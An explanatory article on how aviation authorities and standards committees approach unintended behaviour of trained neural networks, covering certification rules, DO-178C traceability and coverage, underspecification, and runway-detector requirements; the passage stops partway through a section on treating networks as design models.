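# Unspecified behaviour of neural networks in aviation certification: why it resists requirements and how standards bodies propose to handle it

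## How is aircraft software certified, and what changes when part of it is learned?

Before a type of aircraft can carry passengers, a public authority checks that its design is safe, a process called certification. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Much of a modern aircraft's safety depends on software, which runs the flight controls, displays, navigation and cockpit warnings. The company applying for approval, called the applicant, has to show that this software meets its written requirements and that nothing else in it can endanger the aircraft.

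That argument is harder to make for a neural network, because engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. They choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists vision-based navigation, obstacle sensing and speech-to-text among the functions that conventional programming can hardly provide but machine learning often can. A network that fits its examples may still have unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that no requirement calls for, whether harmless or not. The usual methods for finding such behaviour date from when people wrote all the code.

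The authorities make the rules, but committees of engineers from industry, research and the authorities write most of the detailed standards. These committees belong to SAE International and RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. A European and an American body often publish the same text under different numbers. For example, RTCA's DO-178C is also EUROCAE's ED-12C. The main committees for machine learning are SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's Working Group 114 (WG-114), which are working on a joint standard.

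### A regulation and a means of compliance

For large passenger aircraft, the main requirements are in two short provisions, numbered 25.1301 and 25.1309 in both Europe and the United States. Europe adds the prefix CS, for certification specification. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* requires each item of installed equipment to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function", and the American rule uses the same words. The intended function is what a system is meant to do, as defined by the applicant and accepted by the authority.

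Provision 25.1309 covers the conditions in which equipment must work. The current American text, from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), has been in force since September 2024. It requires equipment whose improper functioning would reduce safety to "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions". Passenger entertainment and similar conveniences must only avoid impairing safety or disturbing that equipment, whether or not they are working. The previous American wording, in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), was "intended functions under any foreseeable operating condition", and much of the writing on machine learning still uses that phrase.

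For conventional equipment, the conditions form a manageable list. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) points applicants to the operating envelope in the flight manual, to turbulence, lightning and precipitation, and to conditions inside the aircraft such as vibration, heat and variations in electrical power. Laboratories have standard tests for many of these. The list grows when a function depends on camera images. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) is the report of an industry project with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. For a more autonomous flight control function, it lists conditions including rain, icing, snow, dust, viewing angles, changes of lighting and degraded sensors. It adds that the possible conditions can be infinite, so an applicant may need to bound them.

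A third European provision, CS 25.1302, covers equipment that pilots use. According to EASA, the equipment's operationally relevant behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene.

None of these provisions specifies how an applicant should demonstrate the result. For that, applicants use a means of compliance, a method the authority accepts for showing that a regulation is met. The FAA publishes such methods in advisory circulars. Its circular on 25.1309 offers "acceptable means, but not the only means", and has no force of law. In Europe, EASA issues certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material under Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, as set out in its *Executive Director Decision 2021/015/R* (2021). The authorities recognise industry standards such as DO-178C as one acceptable means of compliance.

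Vidot and colleagues expect neural networks to require no change to the regulations, as long as training ends before the software goes on board. But they find that the standards do not give enough guidance for a complete demonstration when the software contains a learned part.

### How severity sets the effort

The second half of 25.1309 deals with failure conditions. These are states that affect the aircraft, its occupants or other people, and that failures or errors cause or contribute to. The applicant sorts them by their worst effect, and the more severe the effect, the rarer the condition must be. The probabilities below are the FAA's, averaged per flight hour. The letters are development assurance levels (DALs), which set how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

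| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins or significant extra crew workload | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
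| Minor | Slight loss of safety margins, slight extra workload | about 10⁻³, with no calculation needed | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur 0.09 times on average. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that the condition is not anticipated during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* sets the same two requirements.

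These numbers suit parts that break, such as pumps and sensors, because engineers can estimate how often they fail. Software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present from the first flight and has an effect whenever an input triggers it. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, while an error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or one made by crew or maintenance staff. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one.

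Engineers used to find errors in simple systems by testing everything. The FAA acknowledges that this doesn't work for complex or highly integrated systems, where nobody can determine all the system's states or the number of tests becomes impractical. Applicants instead use development assurance, which consists of planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that errors have been found and corrected. The authority accepts this disciplined process, which is stricter for level A software than for level D, instead of a calculated probability that the software contains a bug. Much of the argument over neural networks is about whether an equally convincing process exists for them.

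*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that the level depends on the system's architecture as well as the severity of the failure. A design in which other parts mitigate the failure can affect the level of any one part. The white paper came from a French and Canadian research programme, and the group that wrote it included members from Airbus, Thales and Safran.

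### From aircraft function to tested code

An aircraft may, for example, have a function that warns the crew if it nears the ground with its landing gear up. At the highest level of development, engineers follow ARP4754, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-79. They define the function and carry out a functional hazard assessment, asking what happens if the warning is absent, late or false. The severity of those effects determines the assurance level. The engineers then allocate the function to systems, here a height sensor, gear sensors and a warning computer, and write requirements for each. They validate the requirements by checking that they are the right ones, and later verify that the finished system meets them.

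DO-178C applies to the requirements assigned to software. Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, which a programmer can turn into source code without further information. Programmers then write the code, and engineers derive tests from the requirements rather than from the code.

Traceability means that documented links run in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that correspond to it. Engineers can follow these links down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and up from the code to find any that nobody asked for. Vidot and colleagues write that the purpose is that "each line of embedded code can be justified".

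Some requirements arise during design and do not trace to a higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and they must go to the safety assessment. For example, a designer may decide to average the height signal over half a second because the sensor is noisy. No system requirement mentions averaging, yet the choice delays the warning. The standard therefore allows behaviour that the original specification lacked, provided that someone writes it down and the safety engineers examine it.

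The process also has a check for behaviour that slipped in without anyone writing it down. Suppose the requirement is to warn when height is below 1,000 feet and the gear is up, and the code is this:

```
warn = (height_ft < 1000) and gear_up
if maintenance_flag: warn = False
return warn
```

The tester uses the requirement to write tests at low and high altitudes with the gear up and down. Every test passes. Structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code those tests ran, then shows that the assignment on the second line never ran. No test reached it because no requirement mentions a maintenance flag.

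The team now has to explain the line. If it implements a requirement that the tester overlooked, they add the missing test. If it is there because mechanics need to silence the warning on the ground, they write the missing requirement, probably a derived one, and the safety engineers ask what happens if the flag stays set in flight. If nobody can give a reason for the line, they remove it.

The assurance level determines how detailed the measurement must be. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the first line of the example, three tests are enough: low with gear up, low with gear down, and high with gear up. The first produces a warning, and each of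 the others changes one condition, which removes the warning.

Even in ordinary code, a line that ran during a test may be wrong for some other input, and coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement. Coverage still helps guard against unintended behaviour because, in hand-written software, such behaviour often comes from a specific piece of code that a reviewer can find, question and delete.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

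A neural network is a chain of simple calculations in layers. An input layer receives numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image; one or more hidden layers transform them; an output layer delivers the result, such as the position of a runway. In the basic design each node takes the outputs a₁ to aₙ of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

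output = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A common activation function, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −2, and no bias, the sum is −1 and the node outputs 0. Changing the second weight to −0.5 makes the output 0.5. The values of the weights and biases determine what a particular network does. Even the small network that Redman and colleagues draw as an illustration, with three inputs, three hidden layers of six nodes and two outputs, has 102 weights.

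In supervised learning, the weights come from labelled examples. To build a runway detector, engineers collect images and attach to each the correct answer. Vidot and colleagues explain the appeal: nobody can put into words every way a runway may look in all weather, light and sensor conditions, so developers use perhaps millions of images in the hope that the data will complete the requirements. A loss function ℓ then scores how far the network's answer for an image xᵢ lies from the label uᵢ. Training searches for the weights, together called θ, that make the average score over all n examples small:

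L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁; θ), u₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ; θ), uₙ)]

Here h is the function the network computes. The search usually uses gradient descent. The program works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In this basic form, the loss is calculated only from the n examples. For inputs between or beyond those examples, the network's outputs depend on its structure and on where the search happened to stop.

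Delseny and colleagues give three reasons why the result differs from the function the developers wanted. The chosen structure may be unable to represent that function exactly. The training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs. The search may settle on weights that are good but not the best available. All three can occur even when the training program has no bugs, so correcting programming errors does not remove them.

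Developers usually divide the labelled data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, compare design choices such as the number of layers on the validation set, and hold back the test set to measure the result. They may also prune the network by deleting the weights that contribute least to its outputs. Redman and colleagues report that deleting more than 90 per cent of the weights often reduces performance only slightly, and they compare pruning to removing dead code from software. The comparison holds only in part, because pruning selects weights by their numerical effect and not, as with dead code, by whether they serve a requirement. The remaining weights still trace to no requirement.

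After that the developers freeze the network, so its weights become constants that the aircraft carries like any other fixed data. Current standards work mainly concerns networks of this kind. Delseny et al. and Vidot et al. consider only supervised training that ends before the system enters service, and the AFE 87 project concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not keep learning in operation. The network in the aircraft is therefore the one the authority examined, and a correct implementation gives the same output for the same input on every flight. The applicant still has to establish how that fixed function responds to inputs that appeared in none of the three datasets.

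## What do safety standards mean by emerging or unintended behaviour?

Engineers often use "emergent", "unexpected" and "unintended" interchangeably to describe an unforeseen response from a trained network. "Emergent" and "emerging" cause the most confusion because they have other meanings in systems engineering, requirements work and research on language models.

### Four uses of "emergent"

Systems engineers call a behaviour emergent when a whole system shows it but none of its parts does alone. For example, a pilot and a responsive flight control system can each behave well and still produce a growing oscillation together, because each keeps correcting for the other's delayed reaction. Inspecting either one separately would not reveal the oscillation, so engineers look for such effects by analysing and testing the integrated system, whether or not any part of it uses machine learning.

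In requirements work the word has a milder meaning. Vidot and colleagues write that the requirements for a piece of software come either from the system above it or "from its own behavior (emerging functions)". The half-second averaging of a height signal, in the landing gear example, is a function of this kind, and the team records it as a derived requirement. (The same survey also uses "emerging functions" for new products such as vision-based navigation, which is a different matter again.)

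In a trained network, "emerging" behaviour is behaviour that comes from the data and the training. Darren Cofer, a verification specialist at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace and a member of SAE's G-34 committee, wrote a 2021 conference paper on unintended behaviour in learning-enabled systems. In a later talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, he says that unintended behaviour in current airborne software can be traced to something identifiable, such as specific lines of code or an element of a design model. In a learned system, it "may emerge from the data used to train the system", and there may be no such line or element to find.

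Researchers on large language models call an ability "emergent" when larger models have it and small ones don't, such as arithmetic with long numbers, and they often welcome it. This meaning matters less for a small network that engineers train for one task and then freeze, though it could matter if they adapted a large pre-trained model and left in abilities the aircraft doesn't need. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers only machine learning and deep learning. EASA groups generative AI based on large language models with hybrid techniques, which it leaves to later issues.

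Authors sometimes switch between these uses within a few lines. In a talk on safety, Johnson (2022) first attributes emerging, unexpected behaviour to the complexity of networks with many learning sub-components, and then says that machine-learning systems "emerge" from training data. Both descriptions fit a neural network, whose output depends on all its weights acting together. But an engineer guided by the first would examine the interactions between parts, while one guided by the second would examine the dataset.

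Certification of neural networks mainly concerns learned emerging properties, which arise from data and training without anyone specifying them. These properties can be useful. For example, a runway detector that recognises a runway unlike any in its training images relies on internal patterns that no engineer specified, and that ability is the reason for using a network. The certification problem is that unintended behaviour can come with this ability.

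### The wording in aviation documents

Concern about unintended behaviour predates machine learning. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) quotes DO-178C on the purpose of software verification, which is that the finished code must satisfy its requirements and provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". A companion document, DO-248C, says one purpose of structural coverage analysis is to help demonstrate that absence. Cofer paraphrases the goal as software that implements its requirements "and nothing else". In hand-written code, unintended functionality mostly means leftover or unexplained code, like the maintenance flag that silenced the landing gear warning.

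The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE began its work on machine learning with a Statement of Concerns, which the two bodies published within a week of each other in 2021 as AIR6988 and ER-022. The full text is on sale, and the public descriptions are short. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is a 61-page review of whether current software, hardware and system standards suit the way developers typically build systems with AI and machine learning. EUROCAE's announcement of *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) is blunter and describes a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". Neither description mentions unintended or emergent behaviour.

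The committee's leaders did mention it in a conference keynote three months earlier. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, told AI researchers that one verification challenge was to "detect unintended and unexpected behavior" of neural networks. This challenge concerns unintended behaviour in the learned sense, and they listed it alongside detecting abnormal or adversarial inputs (the latter are altered to mislead the network) and checking how much an algorithm's results change when its training set changes. The keynote also outlined the Statement of Concerns, including its classification of AI techniques, gap analysis, areas of concern, and use cases for aircraft and air traffic management.

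In their survey, Vidot and colleagues, two of whom worked at Airbus, list unintended behaviour under its own heading among the certification problems. They write that the learning phase could introduce "unexpected behavior that we cannot measure or prevent using usual activities", so nobody can guarantee that it won't occur in operation. Gabreau, who co-chaired the EUROCAE group, was one of the survey's four authors, so the survey and the keynote are not independent evidence that the industry shares this worry.

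EASA lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" as one of the main challenges for its guidance. It puts the term in quotation marks and includes robustness in the same entry. Other entries cover development errors, the uncertainties particular to machine learning, the correctness and completeness of datasets, and the limits of human comprehension of a model. Since development errors have their own entry, EASA does not seem to regard unintended behaviour as just another name for them.

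By 2023 the joint committee had turned the phrase into things an engineer could check. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, outlines the process in the committee's planned standard, AS6983. In that outline, developers show the absence of unintended behaviour in a trained model under three headings:

- Generalisation is about how the network responds to new inputs that lie inside its operational design domain (ODD), the defined range of conditions in which it is meant to work, but between the examples it trained on.
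- Stability is about whether a small disturbance to an input near a training example can cause a large change in the output.
- Robustness is about how the network responds near the boundary of the ODD.

All three questions are about which output follows from which input. They can be answered without explaining what a particular weight is for, which differs considerably from having to explain why a line of code exists.

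### How training produces behaviour that nobody asked for

Vidot and colleagues name poor data management, for example biased or mislabelled data, and an inadequate learning process as possible root causes. A small example shows how wrong labels get into the result. Suppose a network estimates from camera images how many metres an aircraft is to the right of a taxiway's centreline. Among 100 training images that look alike, 90 labels correctly give 0 metres and ten wrongly give 10. If the loss is the squared difference between output and label, the output with the lowest average loss is the mean of the labels:

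(90 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 1 metre

Training therefore pushes the network to report that a centred aircraft is a metre off the line, even though the optimisation has worked correctly. If the same people labelled the test images the same way, the test set contains the same mistake, and a network that reproduces it scores better than one that does not.

Perfectly labelled data can still be unrepresentative. Cofer's 2020 slides describe a network that did this task and supplied the centreline position for steering. To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained one version only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Every morning image could have been labelled exactly, and a check of the labels would have passed, but the training data lacked afternoon light conditions. The demonstration was meant to show a safety monitor intervening, and the team chose a poorly trained network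 for that purpose, so it is weak evidence of how often careful developers would make this mistake.

An unrepresentative dataset does particular harm when it lets a network rely on a cue that merely accompanies the thing it should detect. Gabreau and colleagues put the general point briefly: machine-learning models rely on correlation, while explanations need causes. To see what this does to the weights, imagine that in every morning image the edge of a shadow lies exactly along the painted centreline. Let x₁ be the aircraft's offset as measured from the paint and x₂ the offset as measured from the shadow, and let the network be as simple as possible:

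output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In the morning images, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the output is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The training data don't determine how that total is split between the two weights. Because the inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. The table shows three runs. In the afternoon column, the aircraft is still 2 metres right of the line, but the shadow has moved and now indicates 2 metres left.

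| Starting weights (paint, shadow) | Trained weights (paint, shadow) | Morning output, true offset 2 m | Afternoon output, true offset 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, −0.2 | 1, 0 | 2 m | 2 m |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 m | 0 m |
| −0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 2 m | −2 m |

All three networks perform perfectly on any morning test. In the afternoon, one still works, the second's output indicates that the aircraft is centred, and the third's output would steer the aircraft further off the line.

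The term for this situation, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. The researchers looked for this effect by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then compared the copies on "stress tests", inputs altered or selected to probe a particular requirement.

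In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. On the ordinary test images the copies averaged about 76 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points, so test scores gave almost no basis for choosing between them. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average was about 20 per cent and the standard deviation about 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The accuracy of a second group of 30 networks, which all started from the same pre-trained model, also varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones.

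D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medicine. Networks that detected diabetic eye disease about equally well on familiar kinds of image differed more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Other networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, where the timing of tests partly reflects hospital routine. When the researchers shifted the recorded times, models that had scored similarly on the unaltered records differed more in their results. This resembles the shadow example, with the hospital's timetable as the accompanying cue.

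These experiments from 2020 used photographs and medical data, and they measure how much the copies differ, which is only part of the problem. In the pixelation test, the average fell by 56 points, while the copies differed from one another by two or three. Most of the drop was common to all 50 networks and came from a kind of input that training had not prepared them for. The smaller differences between networks came from the random seed. They still matter to an applicant because they mean that evidence from one training run does not automatically apply to the next, even when the data and program stay the same.

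Cofer adds a cause inside the network. In a network of rectified linear units, each hidden node is either off, with an output of zero, or on. Each input switches on some combination of nodes, and for each combination the network computes a different linear formula. The small illustrative network in the AFE 87 report, with 18 hidden nodes, has up to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, though many may be impossible to reach. Cofer is concerned that an input unlike the training examples can produce a new combination, and with it an unexpected and possibly dangerous output. A new combination need not be harmful, since combinations that never occurred in training also arise in networks that generalise well.

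### Is it different from an ordinary error?

Strictly speaking, an error violates a requirement and unintended behaviour may violate none, but in practice people who write about certification do not keep the two apart. For example, Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev analysed an experimental collision-avoidance network from Boeing with Marabou, a program that searches mathematically for inputs on which a network breaks a stated property. When another aircraft was flying in the same direction and was dangerously close, at less than 2,750 metres, the network always turned its own aircraft away. It did not turn away when the other aircraft was approaching and had reached the minimum distance. Cofer labels this "unintended behavior", but by the strict definition it is an error. Turning away from an approaching aircraft is what a collision-avoidance function is for, and the analysts had to state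 that property before Marabou could find a violation.

A runway detector might receive an image of a motorway and report a runway. If its requirements state only how accurate the position must be when a runway is in view, this output violates none of them and is unspecified behaviour. If the applicant adds a requirement to report "no runway" when there is none, the same output from the same network becomes an error. The classification therefore depends on what the applicant wrote down. It also depends on whether one considers the detector alone or the whole aircraft. If the false runway could lead the aircraft into danger, the design has a problem under 25.1309, however the detector's own requirements are worded.

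Requirements for learned functions complicate this further because they are often statistical. If 99 per cent of position estimates must be within 5 metres, a single estimate 40 metres out is wrong but doesn't violate the requirement. The 1 per cent of estimates allowed to have larger errors could all occur at one airport at sunset, in which case the network would fail consistently in a recognisable situation and still meet its specification.

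The distinction does matter for finding the behaviour. A test compares an output with an expected result taken from a requirement, so behaviour that no requirement covers cannot fail a test. In conventional software, reviewers can also start from the code and ask what each piece is for. Cofer's main argument is that a network offers no equivalent, because its weights do not represent separate design decisions. Conventional software can have missing requirements too, but its extra behaviour comes from a limited amount of code that somebody chose to write, whereas a network returns an output for every possible image, including those nobody considered.

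Underspecification also fits awkwardly with the way aviation normally gains assurance, which is by looking for mistakes. Gabreau and colleagues describe how the committee's members list the ways each phase of machine-learning development can introduce a fault, work out the worst credible effect of each fault on the model, and set objectives to prevent or catch it. But none of the three taxiing networks in the table contains a programming mistake, and the good one came out of the same process as the bad ones.

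The mistake was arguably in the data. If the training set had included afternoon images, the shadow would no longer have matched the paint and the ambiguity would have disappeared. Adding data seems to work for any condition that somebody thinks of, but it relies on developers being able to tell when a dataset covers everything relevant. Vidot and colleagues call representativeness "a quite challenging problem".

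How much behaviour counts as unintended depends on what one accepts as the specification. Gabreau and colleagues ask how datasets might contribute to it. If the examples in a dataset were the whole specification, every response to a new image would be unspecified, including the correct ones, and every useful network would have unintended behaviour. Most authors therefore judge unintended behaviour by its effect on safety. Vidot and colleagues single out the unintended behaviours that affect it. In Cofer's 2020 slides, the network "may still contain surprises", but the system counts as having no unintended functionality if the components around the network keep those surprises from affecting safety. The FAA-sponsored property called innocuity similarly allows behaviour that nobody required if its effect on safety is acceptable.

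How hard that is to show depends on the network. In 2023 Cofer thought it feasible, even at level A, for small networks with a few numerical inputs of known range, using formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Cofer did not think it feasible yet for complex networks, such as those that interpret camera images. Cofer's reading of current practice is that at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, engineers test the software against its requirements as a black box, and the standard requires nothing related to unintended function.

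## Why can a network's behaviour not be written down and traced as requirements?

Whether a network's behaviour counts as unintended depends on what the applicant wrote down, but two problems limit how much writing more requirements can help. Specifiability is the ability to state in requirements what a system should do, and nobody can do this completely for a task such as recognising a runway. Traceability fails because no single weight in a network implements any particular requirement.

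An incomplete specification and an unexplained implementation can each occur without the other. A hand-written runway detector that looks for two long, converging edges has an incomplete specification, even though an engineer can explain every line of its code. The weights of a network that reproduces a published table are unexplained, although the table specifies its behaviour completely.

### Why words cannot define what a runway looks like

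*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of detecting other aircraft. A radar manufacturer knows the properties of the signal the radar emits, can predict the echo using physics, and uses standard algorithms to convert the echo into a distance. Engineers can model each step and write requirements for it. A camera receives light that varies with the sun, the weather and the background, and its images contain no direct measurement of distance. Nobody has a practical model of all that variation, so engineers train a network on the whole task and measure how well it performs.

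Even familiar objects are hard to define, as Delseny and colleagues show with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out wheelchair users. Writing "person" instead includes them, but then "person" needs a definition, and so do the words used to define it. Delseny and colleagues point out that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. This causes more problems in machine learning because the concept in the requirement is so far from the data the system receives. The landing gear warning could rely on "below 1,000 feet" because its software received a number in feet, whereas a runway detector receives only the brightness of pixels.

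Listing the acceptable images would not work either. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels with 256 levels of grey can show 256⁶²⁵ patterns, a number with about 1,500 digits. A complete specification would have to separate the patterns that show a runway from all the others, and nobody knows a rule that does this.

Aravantinos and Diehl reach the same conclusion in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by considering how engineers design software. If engineers could break runway recognition down into low-level requirements, they could program it directly and would not need a network. This argument is convincing for perception, but it doesn't apply to networks chosen because they run faster than an existing program.

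### Requirements for a runway detector

Applicants can still write down a good deal. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through many of the steps for an experimental landing system with a camera in the aircraft's nose. A network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and conventional geometry turns the corners into the aircraft's position. The requirements below are for the network that draws the box.

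| Level | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| System | While the aircraft is in the approach cone, the system shall estimate its position and orientation relative to the runway. |
| Network | The network shall draw a box that contains the whole runway, with a margin of 5 to 20 pixels on each side. It shall fail to do so for longer than two seconds in fewer than 1 approach in 10,000. |
| ODD | The aircraft is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, on a path descending at 2.2° to 3.8° and within 4° of the centreline. Yaw and roll are within 10° either way, and pitch is between −8° and 0°. The aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway, which has standard threshold stripes and is fully visible in clear daylight. |
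| Data | The images shall cover every range in the ODD, in the proportions expected in service. Each label shall give the runway's four corners to within 2 pixels. |

The ODD and the idea of a box with a margin come from Cappi and colleagues. The rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), whose example hazard analysis rates an undetected runway as a major failure condition. The other numbers are illustrative.

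Even the network requirement took some care to write. Without an upper limit on the margin, a box around the entire image would pass. The requirement specifies two seconds because a failure rate per approach means little without a definition of a failed approach. At 70 metres per second, the flight from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles takes about 77 seconds, and a camera taking ten images a second would produce about 770 images. Missing 50 of them in a row might matter, although missing one probably doesn't.

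The ODD also reflects practical limits. Cappi and colleagues allowed only one candidate runway because an object detector on its own can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. They specified clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, the source of their synthetic images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. A later version of their image generator removed that limit by adding Microsoft Flight Simulator, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still restricts the same task to clear daylight. The available data therefore partly determined the requirement, whereas in conventional development the requirement comes first.

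The ODD describes the aircraft's situation, but the network receives an image. Cappi and colleagues' first attempt at an ODD for images was the infinite set of all images that a camera could record during a landing, which they call unexploitable. They then translate the ODD's conditions into properties that engineers can measure in an image. Position can be translated exactly, because the aircraft's position and the camera's properties determine where the runway's corners appear. For weather, they suggest ranges of contrast and brightness, which is a much looser translation because two images can have the same contrast and brightness and still look completely different.

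### Where the links stop

Aravantinos and Diehl describe a typical trace in conventional software as a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement the function implements. The trace is useful because it makes someone think about why the code is there.

For the runway detector, engineers can trace such links from the system requirement down to individual images. An image taken 1.8 nautical miles out and 2° left of the centreline provides evidence for that distance and angle in the ODD. Engineers can also check for parts of the ODD that have no images and for images that fall outside the ODD.

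Requirements can be traced as far as training, but not to the purpose of individual weights. Durand and colleagues trained their detector on 28,442 images, which gave each weight a value that helped reduce the average loss. An engineer can change one weight and calculate the effect on the output for a particular image, but this doesn't show what the weight is for, and the effect may be quite different for another image. The engineer could label every weight with the number of the network requirement, but the labels would all be the same and wouldn't help anyone find a weight that should not be there.

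The claim that the network implements every requirement therefore has to rest on measured performance, and the claim that every part of it has a reason loses its usual evidence altogether. The requirements in the table leave at least three things open:

- They set no particular output for an image without a suitable runway, such as one of a motorway or a cloud.
- They do not restrict which features of an image the network relies on, so it may use the runway's outline, the tyre marks or the colour of the grass.
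- They limit how often the network fails inside the ODD but not how. It might draw no box or put a confident box around a taxiway.

Changing the ODD can also reclassify a network's behaviour without changing the network. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped early, Durand and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit. One of their suggested responses is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the requirement. Failures beyond that distance would then count as unspecified behaviour instead of violations of a requirement. This is acceptable only if something reliably prevents the aircraft from using the detector there.

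### Treating the data as the detailed requirement

If nobody can describe a runway in words, the labelled images might serve as the description. Delseny and colleagues consider the dataset part of the specification and conclude that it must meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency as any other part. Aravantinos and Diehl go further and replace the low-level requirements with the training data, the network's structure and the training settings. The best argument for this is that low-level requirements have to give a programmer everything needed to write the code, and these three items give a training program everything needed to produce the network.

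In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried a version of the idea on a system that reads airport signs. They wrote requirements for images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, height and sideways offset. They tagged the images so that software could link each one to the requirements it helped to meet. These conditions make 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, but as worded, the requirements can be met by including each condition, without including every combination. A dataset could meet them even if snow appeared only in the morning. That would leave the same kind of ambiguity as in the taxiing network's training images, where the shadow always matched the painted line.

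Aravantinos and Diehl argue that linking every image to the requirement "detect runways during landing" would justify none of them individually, so they add a "domain coverage model" that splits the domain into smaller sets of conditions. The division is too coarse if too many images belong to one set and too fine if hardly any do, but they do not define how many is too many or too few.

The more basic objection is that an example specifies much less than a rule. "Warn below 1,000 feet" applies at 437 feet even if nobody tested that height, whereas a labelled image specifies the right answer only for that image. Training determines the network's answers for all other images, and nobody reviewed those answers as requirements. Images also contain regularities that nobody intended. In Cappi and colleagues' real landing footage, the runways lie slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because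 of where the cameras were in the cockpits. If the dataset is the requirement, it is unclear whether the requirement includes this offset.

A network also usually gets some of its examples wrong, which would be odd for software that is supposed to meet its detailed requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that nobody can expect every test to pass. In a review they reprint from a conference that rejected their paper, the reviewer objected that linking requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. This seems right, because the links show what the developers gave the network to learn from, which is useful for finding gaps, but not what it learned.

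An applicant can narrow the problem by making the network less general. Durand and colleagues included in their training data the runways at all 65 airports served by their company's cargo airline, as well as those at alternate airports. Their detector then needs to recognise only the runways on a known list rather than every runway in the world, although light, weather and season still vary at each one.

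### Treating the network as a design or as configuration data

Another approach treats the trained network as a design model, which existing standards define as a model detailed enough to write code from. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, propose training the network before software development begins and then giving the finished network to the software team. Software teams already commonly work from other kinds of model in this way. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so programmers can implement it exactly and link each part of the code to the corresponding part of the network.

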